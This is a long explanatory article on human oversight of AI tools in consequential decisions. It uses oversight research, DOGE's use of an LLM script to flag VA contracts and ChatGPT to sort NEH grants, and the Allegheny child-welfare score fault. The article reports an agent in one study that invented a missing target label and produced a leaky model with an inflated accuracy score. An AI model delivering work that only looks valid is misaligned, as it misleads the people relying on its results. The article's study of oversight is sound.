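# Can the people who build AI tools supervise their use in consequential decisions?

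## Two kinds of knowledge that supervision needs

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that at least one person supervises an AI system, usually someone with the authority to change what the system does or undo its effects. Governments and companies rely on it where a wrong output can do serious harm. In parts of the United States, judges see a computed risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant, and child-protection workers see one before deciding whether to investigate a family. Some hospitals run software that highlights suspected bleeding on a head scan for the radiologist. A person usually makes the final decision, and much of the case for using the software depends on the hope that this person will catch its mistakes.

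An overseer's job is to notice and correct an AI tool's errors before or after they take effect. What the overseer has to know is less settled, but it seems to include some technical understanding and some domain expertise. The people who design, train, prompt or configure the tool (its builders) have technical understanding. They know how it produces its outputs and under what conditions those outputs go wrong. Doctors, loan officers and caseworkers have domain expertise, which lets them tell a good decision from a bad one in their field. An organisation that chooses builders as overseers runs the risk that they cannot judge decisions in a field where they may never have worked. If it chooses doctors or caseworkers instead, they may miss faults in software they did not make.

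Correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how the law places people inside automated decisions, lists nine kinds of role. A person may give reasons for the decision, protect the dignity of whoever it affects, answer for it afterwards, or just slow it down. Some of these roles require very little knowledge, but correcting errors requires a lot. Crootof and colleagues complain that regulators worried about an algorithm's weaknesses tend to add a human without asking whether the human and the machine together will do any better.

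### The argument

Take an invented case. A benefits office uses a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that generates text in reply to instructions, to summarise the medical files of people who claim disability payments and to recommend a yes or a no. One overseer reads the recommendations. The argument that this overseer will let many errors through runs like this:

1. An overseer can correct an error only after noticing it.
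2. Some errors show only to someone who knows the field. The summary lists a claimant's drugs correctly and calls the illness mild; a physician sees that nobody prescribes that combination for a mild case.
3. Some errors show only to someone who knows the tool. The software failed to clear one claimant's text before loading the next, so the summary blends two people into one plausible patient. A builder can find this in the logs. A physician sees an ordinary patient.
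4. Some errors show only to someone who combines both kinds of knowledge. The builder knows that the model never receives the last pages of very long files, which are mostly duplicates and forms. The physician knows that one hospital puts the specialist's verdict at the very end. Only someone who puts these two facts together will go looking for the missing verdict.
5. Few people have both kinds of knowledge.
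6. So a lone overseer will miss many errors.

The claim that supervisors need to know the field has the widest support. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026), a rapid review of studies on AI in research, identified eight competencies that researchers need, and domain expertise combined with oversight of outputs came up most often. A researcher who asks a model to summarise a literature has to know the subject well enough to notice a misrepresented finding. However, the review tallied what other studies reported and did not measure how many errors anyone caught.

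Some errors are visible only to someone with technical knowledge. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) observed 20 professionals (designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists) as they spent 30 minutes on a task from a software company's hiring process. They had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, with the help of an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to take a series of actions with little or no approval of each step. The dataset had no record of who had left, as noted in the written brief. Left to itself, the agent made up a stand-in for the missing record from some of the data columns, then used the same columns to predict it, an error data scientists call label leakage. The resulting model's reported accuracy is above 90 per cent, but it has learned nothing about resignations.

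Of the 20 submissions, 15 got as far as a trained model, and 11 of those contained the leak. A personnel manager who knew exactly why people quit would probably have seen a finished report with an impressive score. Ma and colleagues found that people with data-science expertise more often broke the problem down and questioned the agent's output, while novices more often left the substantive choices to the agent. Participants who delegated more completed more of the task but were also more likely to submit something invalid. The study is small, and Ma and colleagues offer it as a source of hypotheses. It also cannot separate the two kinds of knowledge, because the field in question was data science itself.

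Much less evidence supports the premise about combined knowledge. Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, review earlier experiments on each kind of knowledge and note that researchers have hardly explored how the two interact. In one of those experiments, people who knew about lending placed better-calibrated trust in a tool for peer-to-peer loans. In another, novices kept relying on an AI system regardless of how well it performed. Jung and colleagues then studied both kinds of knowledge together. They had 85 people play a homeowner who asks ChatGPT for five ways to cut an energy bill, and sorted them into four groups by how they rated their own knowledge of energy use and of AI.

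Only one of 20 measures differed between the groups, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 at the usual significance threshold. The difference was in how well people identified appliances, and it was associated with knowledge of AI, not knowledge of energy. This is evidence against the whole argument, but only mild evidence, because the participants graded their own expertise and the experiment tested how well they used a tool on an everyday question, whereas the argument is about catching a tool's errors on a hard one.

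The claim that few people have both kinds of knowledge rests more on everyday observation than on any count. It also depends on how much of each kind the job requires. A caseworker could perhaps learn in an afternoon the main ways an LLM goes wrong, but learning medicine takes years. If the job requires only a little technical understanding, people with enough of both may be much less rare than the claim implies, and most of them will have started out in the field where the tool is used.

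### Three meanings of "understanding its flaws"

A builder who claims to understand a tool's flaws may mean any of three things, and the claim can be true in one sense and false in another.

The weakest sense is knowing that tools of this type fail. Builders usually know this. Anyone who builds with LLMs, for example, knows that they hallucinate, meaning they generate plausible but false content. Knowing this gives builders reason to be careful, but they can't tell from it alone which of a thousand summaries to be careful about.

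Supervision also requires knowing how often this particular tool fails, and on which kinds of cases. That takes validation, which means testing the tool against real outcomes, preferably by people who did not build it and on data that was not used to build it. Until someone compares the benefits office's recommendations with the decisions experienced physicians would have reached, nobody knows the error rate, including the engineers who built the tool, however skilled they are. Testing might show that one recommendation in 20 is wrong and that the errors are concentrated in long files. The office would then know to look at the long files, but not which of them had received wrong recommendations.

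An overseer has to recognise when a particular output about a particular claimant is wrong. This usually takes domain expertise, because the overseer has to know that a recommendation is bad medicine or bad lending. There are exceptions, though. Anyone with a library catalogue can expose an invented reference, and no one could see the leak in the attrition model without technical knowledge.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, divides the work in much the same way. In this framework, developers can monitor a system's aggregate behaviour against benchmarks and see, for instance, that its accuracy is drifting as conditions change. Domain experts judge single outputs and unusual cases. A developer may be the only person who can see that accuracy has fallen from 95 to 90 per cent, but still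 be unable to say which patients the extra errors involve.

### Knowledge is one condition of four

Suppose the benefits office found its rare person, a physician who had also built language models. That person could still be useless as an overseer. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

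- Causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button gives causal power unless it is broken.
- Epistemic access: the overseer has sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- Self-control: the overseer can settle on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it.
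- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to do the job properly. Someone who used a university admissions system to push down applicants of colour would fail here, however well they understood the system.

Domain expertise and technical understanding are both parts of epistemic access, but the overseer also has to know what state the system is in and what each possible intervention would do. Gaube and colleagues break monitoring into steps: the telling signs must be available, the overseer must notice them, and the overseer must interpret them correctly. Expertise helps most with interpretation. Even the physician who builds models can't check a summary against the file if the office's screen shows only the summary.

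Sterz and colleagues think domain expertise may sometimes add to causal power, one of the other conditions, but they credit it with no effect on self-control or intentions. Time pressure reduces epistemic access however much the overseer knows. In extreme cases it also reduces causal power, because the time to override an output runs out before anyone can act. Conflicts of role undermine the overseer's intentions. Their example is a personnel manager who must both make hiring fair and invite only the strongest-looking candidates. A builder whose reputation depends on the tool seems to be in a similar position.

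Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. It damages three of the four conditions, all except causal power. It becomes more likely as the tool improves, because it is sensible to pay less attention to a system that is nearly always right, and people then grow careless after a long run without trouble.

This proposal is conceptual and builds on philosophical accounts of moral responsibility. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" vague because a factory robot and a cancer test call for different standards, and their scheme gives no way to weigh an hour of extra time against a year of extra training. It does show a limit of the argument from two kinds of knowledge, since supervisors who had both kinds would meet, at best, one of the scheme's conditions.

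### What oversight policies require

Most official policies don't go into such detail. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) sorts 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and court rulings, by what they require of the human. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction that an agency can avoid by having someone sign off. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that the human must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the output.

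Green then compared these demands with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably meet them. One reason is automation bias, which causes errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice despite contrary evidence. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged about three times as many to be correct as actually were. Overruling the system can also be a problem. American judges often overrule risk scores, largely to detain people whose scores favored release.

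Policymakers hope to meet the demand that overseers understand the algorithm by attaching explanations to its outputs or by making the model transparent. In the experiments that Green reviews, explanations led people to trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong, and a transparent model made people worse at detecting its errors. These results suggest that giving caseworkers reasons for each score may not make them competent critics of the software. They do not show that technical understanding is useless, because reading an explanation is a poor substitute for having built and tested the system.

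Green argues that supervisors' ignorance is only part of the problem. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making a prediction unaided. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, writing about automated industrial plants, called this kind of assignment "an impossible task". Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Because the human's presence still reassures the public and provides someone to blame, Green would require agencies to show that oversight works before they adopt a tool.

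This evidence comes largely from tools that estimate the risk of a future event, such as a defendant being arrested again. Nobody can see that such an estimate is wrong by looking at it, because the event has not happened. A reader can much more easily catch a summary that contradicts the file in front of them, so Green's pessimism may apply only partly to summaries. He also reports an exception, a child-welfare hotline whose staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Few of the people in these studies had technical understanding, so we cannot learn from the studies whether it would have helped them.

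### Dividing the job

If one person cannot know enough, an organisation can split the work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. An oversight expert does not need to have built the tool, and might be better placed to oversee it if they didn't. Gaube and colleagues make the same distinction and divide the work into layers. In their hospital example, a radiologist overrides a wrong reading of a single head scan, a clinical safety officer watches for declining accuracy over many scans, and a developer retrains the model.

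Splitting the job creates a risk that neither overseer will take responsibility. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their scheme to a hiring system with two designated overseers.

Faas and colleagues also ran workshops in which people from psychology and computer science checked an AI system's marking of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, a little under 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every test and found that ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about working out where the AI was weak and checking there. When they listed what they needed from a better system, insight into the AI's capabilities and how it decides was one of four main requirements. These were design workshops that did not score errors caught, but they suggest that even people with plenty of domain expertise feel they need validation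 results.

### A worked example

In an invented example, the benefits office decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. The physician can spot 20 of the errors, the builder can spot another 10, and the remaining 20 are visible only to someone who combines both kinds of knowledge. Working separately, the physician and the builder can catch 30 errors. If they share evidence, they can catch all 50, because one can mention the missing pages and the other can say what should be on them.

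People sometimes miss errors they could see, for instance when they are tired and skim. Suppose that whoever could see an error notices it 60 per cent of the time.

| Who checks | Errors they could see | Errors they notice at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 20 | 12 |
| Builder alone | 10 | 6 |
| Both, working apart | 30 | 18 |
| Both, sharing evidence | 50 | 30 |

The pair with complete knowledge and ordinary attention catch 30 errors, the same number as two people who never speak to each other but never lose concentration. In this example, pooling knowledge and perfecting attention are equally valuable, so an office that could afford only one would need to find out which costs less.

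False alarms could change these results. If the two people who work apart wrongly overturn just 2 per cent of the 950 correct decisions, they add 19 errors while removing 18. The results also depend on how the errors are divided. If the physician alone could see 18 of the 20 errors counted as needing both kinds of knowledge, the physician could see 38 of the 50 errors, and the builder would have little to contribute. The argument from two kinds of knowledge therefore depends on how many errors need both, which the studies above do not measure.

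There are three objections to the claim that supervision needs both kinds of knowledge. Domain experts may be enough if most harmful errors look wrong to anyone who knows the field. Overseers may need time and authority more than knowledge if they already see errors that they have no chance to act on. And testing may replace both kinds of knowledge if a tool's measured record on past cases is a better guide to where it can be trusted than any person's reading of its outputs.

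## Engineers choosing which US government contracts and grants to cancel

In 2025 people with no background in health care or the humanities used language models to pick out US government contracts and grants to cancel. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk then ran. One of them, a software engineer, wrote a script to screen contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics for veterans. Two others cut grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, writers, schools and libraries, and one of them used ChatGPT to sort the grants. Both agencies still employed people who knew the field, but they had only some power to stop a bad cancellation at the VA and almost none at the NEH.

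### The contract script at Veterans Affairs

In February 2025 President Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Sahil Lavingia started work at the VA on 17 March and finished the first version of his script the next day, using AI to help write the code. The news organisation ProPublica, which obtained the script and interviewed him, reported that he had nearly 15 years' experience as a software engineer and entrepreneur, but no formal training in AI and no experience of health care or government. Lavingia thought that nobody could review so many contracts by hand in the time available, but he doubted that code could do it either.

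The script handled each contract in three steps:

1. It cut the document down to its first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words.
2. It sent this opening to an older OpenAI model, which returned details such as the contract number and the total value.
3. It sent the opening to the model again, this time with Lavingia's criteria for deciding whether the contract was "munchable", his word for one that the VA could cancel.

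Lavingia then gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top. There were more than 2,000 of them.

In a separate article, ProPublica went through the prompts with experts in AI and government procurement, who found faults at every step. They were puzzled that the tool cut contracts off at 10,000 characters, because OpenAI had models that accepted over 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA was already paying for. The opening pages of a contract contain only sparse summary information, so the model assessed most contracts without a description of the contractor's work.

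Asking the model for contract values was unnecessary, since public databases such as USASpending already hold the correct figures. It was also unreliable, because the script sometimes gave the model an outdated version of a contract with a misleadingly large amount, and the model sometimes picked an irrelevant number from the page. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, including some worth as little as $35,000.

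The criteria were also a problem. Lavingia told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag work that VA staff could do themselves. The prompt listed many aspects of patient care but gave no definition that would settle hard cases. The model had to determine which equipment was "critical" and which prices were "reasonable" without information about normal prices, how a VA hospital runs or which contracts federal law requires. It marked internet service for VA offices as munchable because this was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". It also marked a core part of the VA's procurement system.

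In one case the model returned "not found" for every detail of a contract and flagged it anyway. With no evidence that the contract involved essential medical work, the model treated it as administrative support. The contract actually paid to maintain ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients, and its text describes the lifts as critical safety devices.

For more than 500 contracts, the model's reason was that the VA could bring the work in-house. At the time, the VA had a hiring freeze and officials aimed to cut around 80,000 jobs. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies government use of AI, told ProPublica that knowing which jobs a hospital system can do itself takes a sophisticated understanding of medical care, management and staffing.

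Lavingia revised the prompt after seeing results, but ProPublica found that every clarification made in response to past errors concerned contracts the model had failed to flag. He recalled that a DOGE colleague had probably looked at an earlier run and said it was not aggressive enough. Nobody seems to have reported contracts the model had wrongly flagged. A nurse who had read the first hundred results would probably have objected to the ceiling lifts being flagged.

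### What the engineer knew

"I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," Lavingia told ProPublica. He said he had always expected other people to vet the list. So he understood his tool's flaws in the weakest sense, which is knowing that tools of this type fail. But his warning applied equally to every contract on the list, so it could not have helped a reviewer with 2,000 contracts decide where to start.

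Some of the flaws were well within his reach, and others were not. The sorting below is an inference from ProPublica's account.

| Flaw | Who could have noticed it |
|---|---|
| The model was old and saw only the opening pages | Lavingia, who knew both facts |
| The opening pages say little about the work | Procurement staff, or anyone who read a few contracts to the end |
| Correct values were already public | Procurement staff |
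| About 1,100 contracts had the same value | Anyone who sorted the list by value |
| The model found no details and flagged the contract anyway | Anyone who searched the output for "not found" |
| Ceiling lifts and internet service keep a hospital running | Hospital staff |
| The VA could not take the work in-house | Hospital managers, and Lavingia by the time of his interview |

Recognizing the problem of the missing pages took both kinds of knowledge. Lavingia knew where the text stopped, and procurement staff knew what came after that point. A short conversation or an afternoon spent reading ten contracts would have been enough to connect the two facts, without needing a rare person trained in both fields.

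Noticing the $34 million error required no expertise. At that value, those 1,100 contracts would have been worth about $37 billion together, and anybody could see something was wrong with a column that repeated the same large number a thousand times. Lavingia accepted that the script got values wrong and said that VA staff later corrected them.

The errors about patient care mattered most, and avoiding them required domain expertise. Nearly every justification the model gave included some form of the phrase "direct patient care". A better engineer with a newer model could have sent it whole contracts and pulled the contract values from a database, but would still have had to ask someone who works in a hospital whether a gene sequencer counts as patient care.

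Lavingia had limited technical understanding as well as limited domain expertise, so the episode is an imperfect test of what happens when a skilled builder lacks only domain expertise. The experts pointed out, for instance, that he had filled the model's standing instructions with material about diversity programmes and "soft services" even for the step that only copied out a contract number, and that irrelevant instructions can confuse a model. He was also working very fast. An experienced builder with a month to do the work would probably have tested the script on a sample of contracts that VA staff had already judged, and found many of its problems without first learning anything about hospitals.

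### What VA staff could stop

Lavingia said that the VA cancelled nothing on his list without human review. The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, likewise told ProPublica that decisions rested on "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by employees, including the career experts responsible for each contract. If so, people who knew the field checked the output of a tool that someone else had built, as many oversight policies call for.

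There is little direct evidence of how well those checks worked. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the munchable list that the VA later canceled. One paid for maintenance of a gene sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments, and another paid for the analysis of blood samples for a VA research project. Their appearance on the list does not prove that the VA canceled them because of it. Many VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions.

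More is known about the weeks before Lavingia arrived, when DOGE and the VA's leaders were already sending staff lists of contracts to cancel. On 21 February 2025 officials received 1,049 contract actions and had less than 11 hours to review them, get approvals and report back. These figures come from a later review by the VA's Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, which Military Times reported in detail. Some offices missed the deadline. Four days later VA senior advisers and DOGE representatives directed officials to terminate the contracts, though some reviews were incomplete.

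The VA had a questionnaire for these reviews. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a hostile commentary on the Inspector General's findings, it asked whether a contract provided care directly to veterans, whether it needed skills the VA could not hire, and whether it was merely administrative support. Lavingia later put nearly the same questions to his model. The people filling in the questionnaire knew the answers, but a single office working through the whole list would have had about 38 seconds per contract. The VA spread the list over many offices, so each contract got longer than that, but not necessarily long enough for anyone to find out what would happen if the contract ended.

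Staff also had trouble getting anyone to listen. One internal email limited their case for keeping a contract to one sentence of at most 255 characters. Many objected that the contracts paid for vital operations, but VA leaders cancelled them anyway, The Spokesman-Review reported. On 25 February the VA's secretary, Doug Collins, announced nearly $2 billion of cancellations. Within two hours the acting undersecretary for health, Steven Lieberman, warned senior officials by email that over 100 of the cancellations put clinical trials, cancer treatment or suicide prevention at risk, and asked them to reconsider. A top contracting official then ordered a halt to all terminations in progress.

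Lieberman's email probably mostly repeated what the staff below him had already said, but he was senior enough for the objections to have an effect. The Inspector General also found that the number of contracts proposed for termination fell as the reviews went on, which suggests that domain experts removed bad cancellations when they had more time.

In early March the department announced a revised list of 585 cancellations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *VA terminates 585 'non-mission-critical or duplicative' contracts*, the department said career experts had been free to stop any cancellation they thought would harm care. That is hard to reconcile with the accounts of staff whose objections had no effect in February, but the two may describe different weeks. All of this happened before Lavingia wrote any code, so it shows the conditions VA reviewers had recently worked under but not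 how long they had to review his list.

### The Inspector General's review

In June 2025 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the Inspector General to investigate the cancellations. They cited ProPublica's reporting and complained that the VA had used ill-conceived algorithms and cut out meaningful input from its own experts (Government Executive, 2025).

The Inspector General reported in September 2026 that, of 2,210 contract actions reviewed, the VA had terminated 435, terminated and then reinstated 100, and never terminated the other 1,675. A contract action may be a whole contract or a single order under one (Mordowanec, 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*). The Inspector General also found that the VA had set up procedures for reviewing contracts before ending them, and that its contracting officials had generally complied with federal requirements.

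The review found much more serious problems with the figures that the VA sent to Congress. In May 2025 the department reported 446 terminations with a combined value of $120.9 billion. Only 357 of those terminations were real and still in force by April 2026. One contract was listed at more than $21 billion but was worth just over $74 million. A list from July 2025 contained 1,664 contract actions, of which the VA had terminated 366. Most of the others were supply and health-care contracts that it had never terminated, including those for prosthetics, surgical implants and wheelchair ramps.

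Lavingia's script also inflated contract values, but VA officials gave the Inspector General other explanations for the $21 billion. One said that a dashboard for tracking terminations had miscalculated the values, and another said that some errors came from employees who did not know the terminology of federal contracting. So the VA made this kind of mistake without a language model, and lack of domain expertise seems to have been part of the reason there too.

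Military Times mentions algorithms only as one of the senators' concerns. Neither it nor Bureaucracy Times reports that the Inspector General linked any termination to the AI tool. The number of contracts the VA cancelled because of the script is therefore unknown.

The totals put a rough ceiling on the share of flagged contracts that were terminated. Lavingia's script flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and the Inspector General counted 435 terminations that were never reversed. Even if all 435 had been on the munchable list, that would be less than 22 per cent of the flagged contracts. Many of the terminations must have been unrelated to the script, because the VA ordered them before it existed. The comparison is loose, since a contract can contain several actions and the VA also shrank some contracts or let them lapse, but most of the flagged contracts evidently survived.

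That fits both the VA's account of a careful review and the possibility that VA leaders largely ignored the list. The types of services cancelled give the department's account some support. Of the 435 terminated actions, 375 (86 per cent) were for consulting services such as management advice and strategic communications, which reviewers trying to protect patient care might well have agreed to cancel.

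The VA's press secretary, Quinn Slaven, said the report confirmed what the department had always maintained, that it had ended hundreds of wasteful contracts and saved more than $1 billion. He also said the cancellations had "no negative impact whatsoever on VA care and benefits". The Inspector General did not calculate savings. The terminated actions were worth about $1.1 billion over their full terms, a figure that includes money the VA had already spent and does not account for settlement costs. At least one cancellation went badly enough that the VA reversed it. On 25 February 2025 the VA ended a contract for auditing the invoices of companies that examine disabled veterans, and it reinstated the contract about six months later.

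### One question about 1,162 grants

The DOGE staff who worked on the NEH did not write a script of comparable length. Justin Fox and Nathan Cavanaugh came from technology and finance, and *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (Katersky and Charalambous, 2026) reports that neither had worked in government before. They looked for grants that conflicted with the president's executive orders on gender identity and on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Cavanaugh testified that they began by searching for particular words. Fox had his own "detection list", which included "gay", "tribal", "melting pot" and "equality", and he used it to pick out what he called the "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

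Much of this came out through a lawsuit to restore the grants. One of the plaintiffs, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), published a list of the exhibits with its own descriptions. These come from one side of the case, but ACLS (2026) also quotes Fox's prompt word for word. Fox gave ChatGPT the descriptions of 1,162 grants and asked about each one: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in less than 120 characters, starting with yes or no and then explaining briefly. The only other instruction was to avoid two phrases.

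Fox's prompt does not define DEI, and the words "at all" make it so broad that a history of almost any immigrant neighbourhood would qualify. ChatGPT received only a description of each project, and Fox did not ask about the project's scholarly merit or whether the law allowed the NEH to end the grant.

At the VA, many of the errors were mistakes of fact. Here the result would have been bad even if ChatGPT had answered every question correctly. DOGE cut funding for a project about Jewish women who survived the Holocaust. The project is obviously connected with gender and a minority culture, so "yes" would be a reasonable answer to Fox's question. An engineer checking the output for hallucinations might have found nothing wrong, but someone who knew the humanities or the Constitution would have objected to the question.

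Objections had little effect. NEH staff had marked some grants as at risk of promoting DEI or gender ideology, and according to ACLS, Fox labelled them all DEI. The acting chair, Michael McDonald, and the assistant chair for programmes, Adam Wolfson, drew up a list of grants to keep. The NEH's chief information officer told researchers at Dartmouth that DOGE had cancelled their award and that agency staff, himself included, "didn't realize it was happening". The director of research programmes wrote that his division had been unable to reinstate five fellowships.

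ChatGPT was only part of the process. DOGE ended more than 1,400 grants, so over 200 of them were not among the 1,162 that Fox submitted to ChatGPT. Keyword searches and the staff's own risk labels presumably account for some of those 200.

On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal district court in Manhattan declared the terminations unlawful and permanently blocked the government from enforcing them. The grants were worth over $100 million. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) summarises her 143-page opinion. McMahon held that the law that created the NEH did not authorise the terminations. She also held that they violated the First Amendment by targeting speech for its viewpoint, and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by treating characteristics such as race and religion as grounds for cancelling grants.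 She wrote that DOGE's process did not resemble the agency's ordinary grant review.

None of these grounds depends on whether ChatGPT classified the grants accurately. The terminations would presumably have been unlawful even if Fox had read all the descriptions himself and applied the same test. Bloomberg Government's article mentions no appeal, but it appeared only a day after the ruling, and a higher court could still disagree.

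### The experts' power in the two agencies

Cavanaugh testified that the head of each agency had the final decision on cuts, and the NEH chairperson's signature was on that agency's termination notices. But McMahon found that DOGE had drafted and sent the notices without the authority to do so. Both the VA and the NEH formally had a responsible official between the tool and the decision. Those officials at least sometimes changed the outcome at the VA, but the NEH chairperson's signature seems to have made no difference, and a court had to undo the terminations a year later.

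Builders in both places lacked domain expertise, so that alone can't explain why the VA's experts saved more than the NEH's did. Authority is the likelier explanation, which supports the objection that overseers may need power and time more than knowledge. However, a difference in aims weakens the comparison. DOGE and the VA's leaders agreed that cancelling patient care would be a mistake, and a hospital official could appeal to that. Fox and Cavanaugh had set out to end grants connected with DEI. When a lawyer asked Cavanaugh whether he regretted that people might have lost important income, he said no, because reducing the federal deficit was more important, though he conceded that they had not reduced it. An overseer with those aims would probably have let most of the cancellations through, even with a doctorate in history and the authority to restore any grant.

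## Child-welfare call screeners facing wrong risk scores

VA staff with knowledge of hospitals could do little to save a contract until someone senior took up their objections. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had far more say over which families the county investigated. For about 17 months in 2016 and 2017, a software fault gave them wrong risk scores for some families. They knew little about how the software worked, yet they disregarded many of the wrong scores. Green, who is generally sceptical of human oversight, reported this hotline as an exception. The case is the strongest evidence that an overseer can correct a tool's errors without understanding the tool.

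### How the tool scores a family

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports that a child is being abused or neglected. State law obliges the county to investigate reports of physical or sexual abuse. With other reports, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, staff may either investigate or dismiss the report. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help with this choice. The first version worked in four steps:

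1. It drew on county records about everyone named in the report, including past contact with child welfare, criminal history, public benefits and mental health treatment.
2. For each child, one statistical model estimated the chance of another report within two years if the county dismissed this one. A second model estimated the chance of the child going into foster care within two years if the county investigated.
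3. It converted each estimate into a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest).
4. It displayed only the highest score, across both models and all the children.

If the foster-care score reached 18 for any child, the screen also showed a flag that read "mandatory screen-in", meaning the county should investigate. Despite the name, a supervisor could still dismiss the report.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff used the risk score. A caseworker took the call, searched the records, judged the danger to the children and recommended whether to investigate. The caseworker ran the tool only after making that recommendation. A supervisor then read the report and the score together and made the final decision.

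### The fault

Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero. Suppose neighbours had reported a family three times. The query might return no earlier reports, and the tool might then display a score of 8 instead of the correct 14. A screener who opened the family's record would still see all three reports.

Most displayed scores were correct or close to it, but enough were wrong by accident to create a natural experiment that researchers could not ethically have set up. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the score each family should have received and compared it with the score shown to the screener. They excluded reports that the county had to investigate by law and reports about families with an open investigation, which left 11,802 reports.

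If screeners had followed the tool blindly, they would have investigated families with similar displayed scores at similar rates, whether the scores were right or wrong. They did not:

| What the screener saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11–15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |
| Mandatory flag, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory flag shown by mistake | 57% |

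Among families that the tool should have flagged, screeners investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. They were still taking the tool into account, because their decisions changed after it was introduced in August 2016. They investigated 58 per cent of the families it would have flagged before that date and 71 per cent afterwards.

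Their extra investigations also seem to have been justified. When screeners investigated a family whose displayed score of 11–15 was too low, the county opened a case more than half the time, compared with 15 per cent of the time for other families with displayed scores in that range. A second social worker decides whether to open a case after a home visit, so that decision is better evidence of risk than the screener's own, but it still doesn't measure harm to a child.

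Screeners coped less well with scores that were too high. They were somewhat less likely to investigate a family when its mandatory flag was a mistake, but still investigated more than half of those families. Outside the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that screeners corrected overestimates.

In a second paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) reanalysed the hotline's decisions, allowing for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. They again found that screeners caught underestimates. They also found weak evidence of automation bias. A mistaken flag seemed to make an investigation more likely, and the investigations that followed seemed less likely to lead to further action. Only 41 reports in their sample had a mistaken flag, too few to confirm the bias.

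The reanalysis revealed two weaknesses in the natural experiment. First, the fault did not occur at random, and nobody has been able to reproduce it. Families whose scores were too low may have been in more trouble than their corrected scores suggested, so screeners might have investigated many of them anyway. Second, the score's influence on decisions was clearest near the top of the scale. Lower down, screeners may have avoided being misled mainly because they paid little attention to the scores. The finding that screeners did not follow the tool blindly still holds, but these weaknesses make it hard to say how well they recognised wrong scores.

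### Information that did not pass through the tool

The Allegheny screeners had the call and the original records, unlike the physician in the invented benefits office, who had only a blended summary. The screeners could therefore see that a low score did not fit a family with a long history of reports, even if they didn't know the tool well enough to trace the score to a query that wrongly returned zero.

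Independent information can therefore substitute for some technical understanding, but only if the fault behind the wrong score doesn't also affect that information. If the same error had erased the history from the records that screeners read, they would have had only the caller's account to check the score against.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the records was a key reason for the good result. They also point out that screeners had time to read them and that many had learned the job before the tool existed. They could not test any of these explanations because they were studying past decisions. Caseworkers also made a recommendation before they saw the score, which presumably made them harder to sway.

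Authority mattered as well, as it had at the VA. Screeners dismissed about a third of the reports with a mandatory flag.

The tool displayed a score with no reasons. If it had also listed the values behind the score, screeners might have noticed the false zeros and discovered the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners could just as easily have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

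### How screeners reasoned about the score

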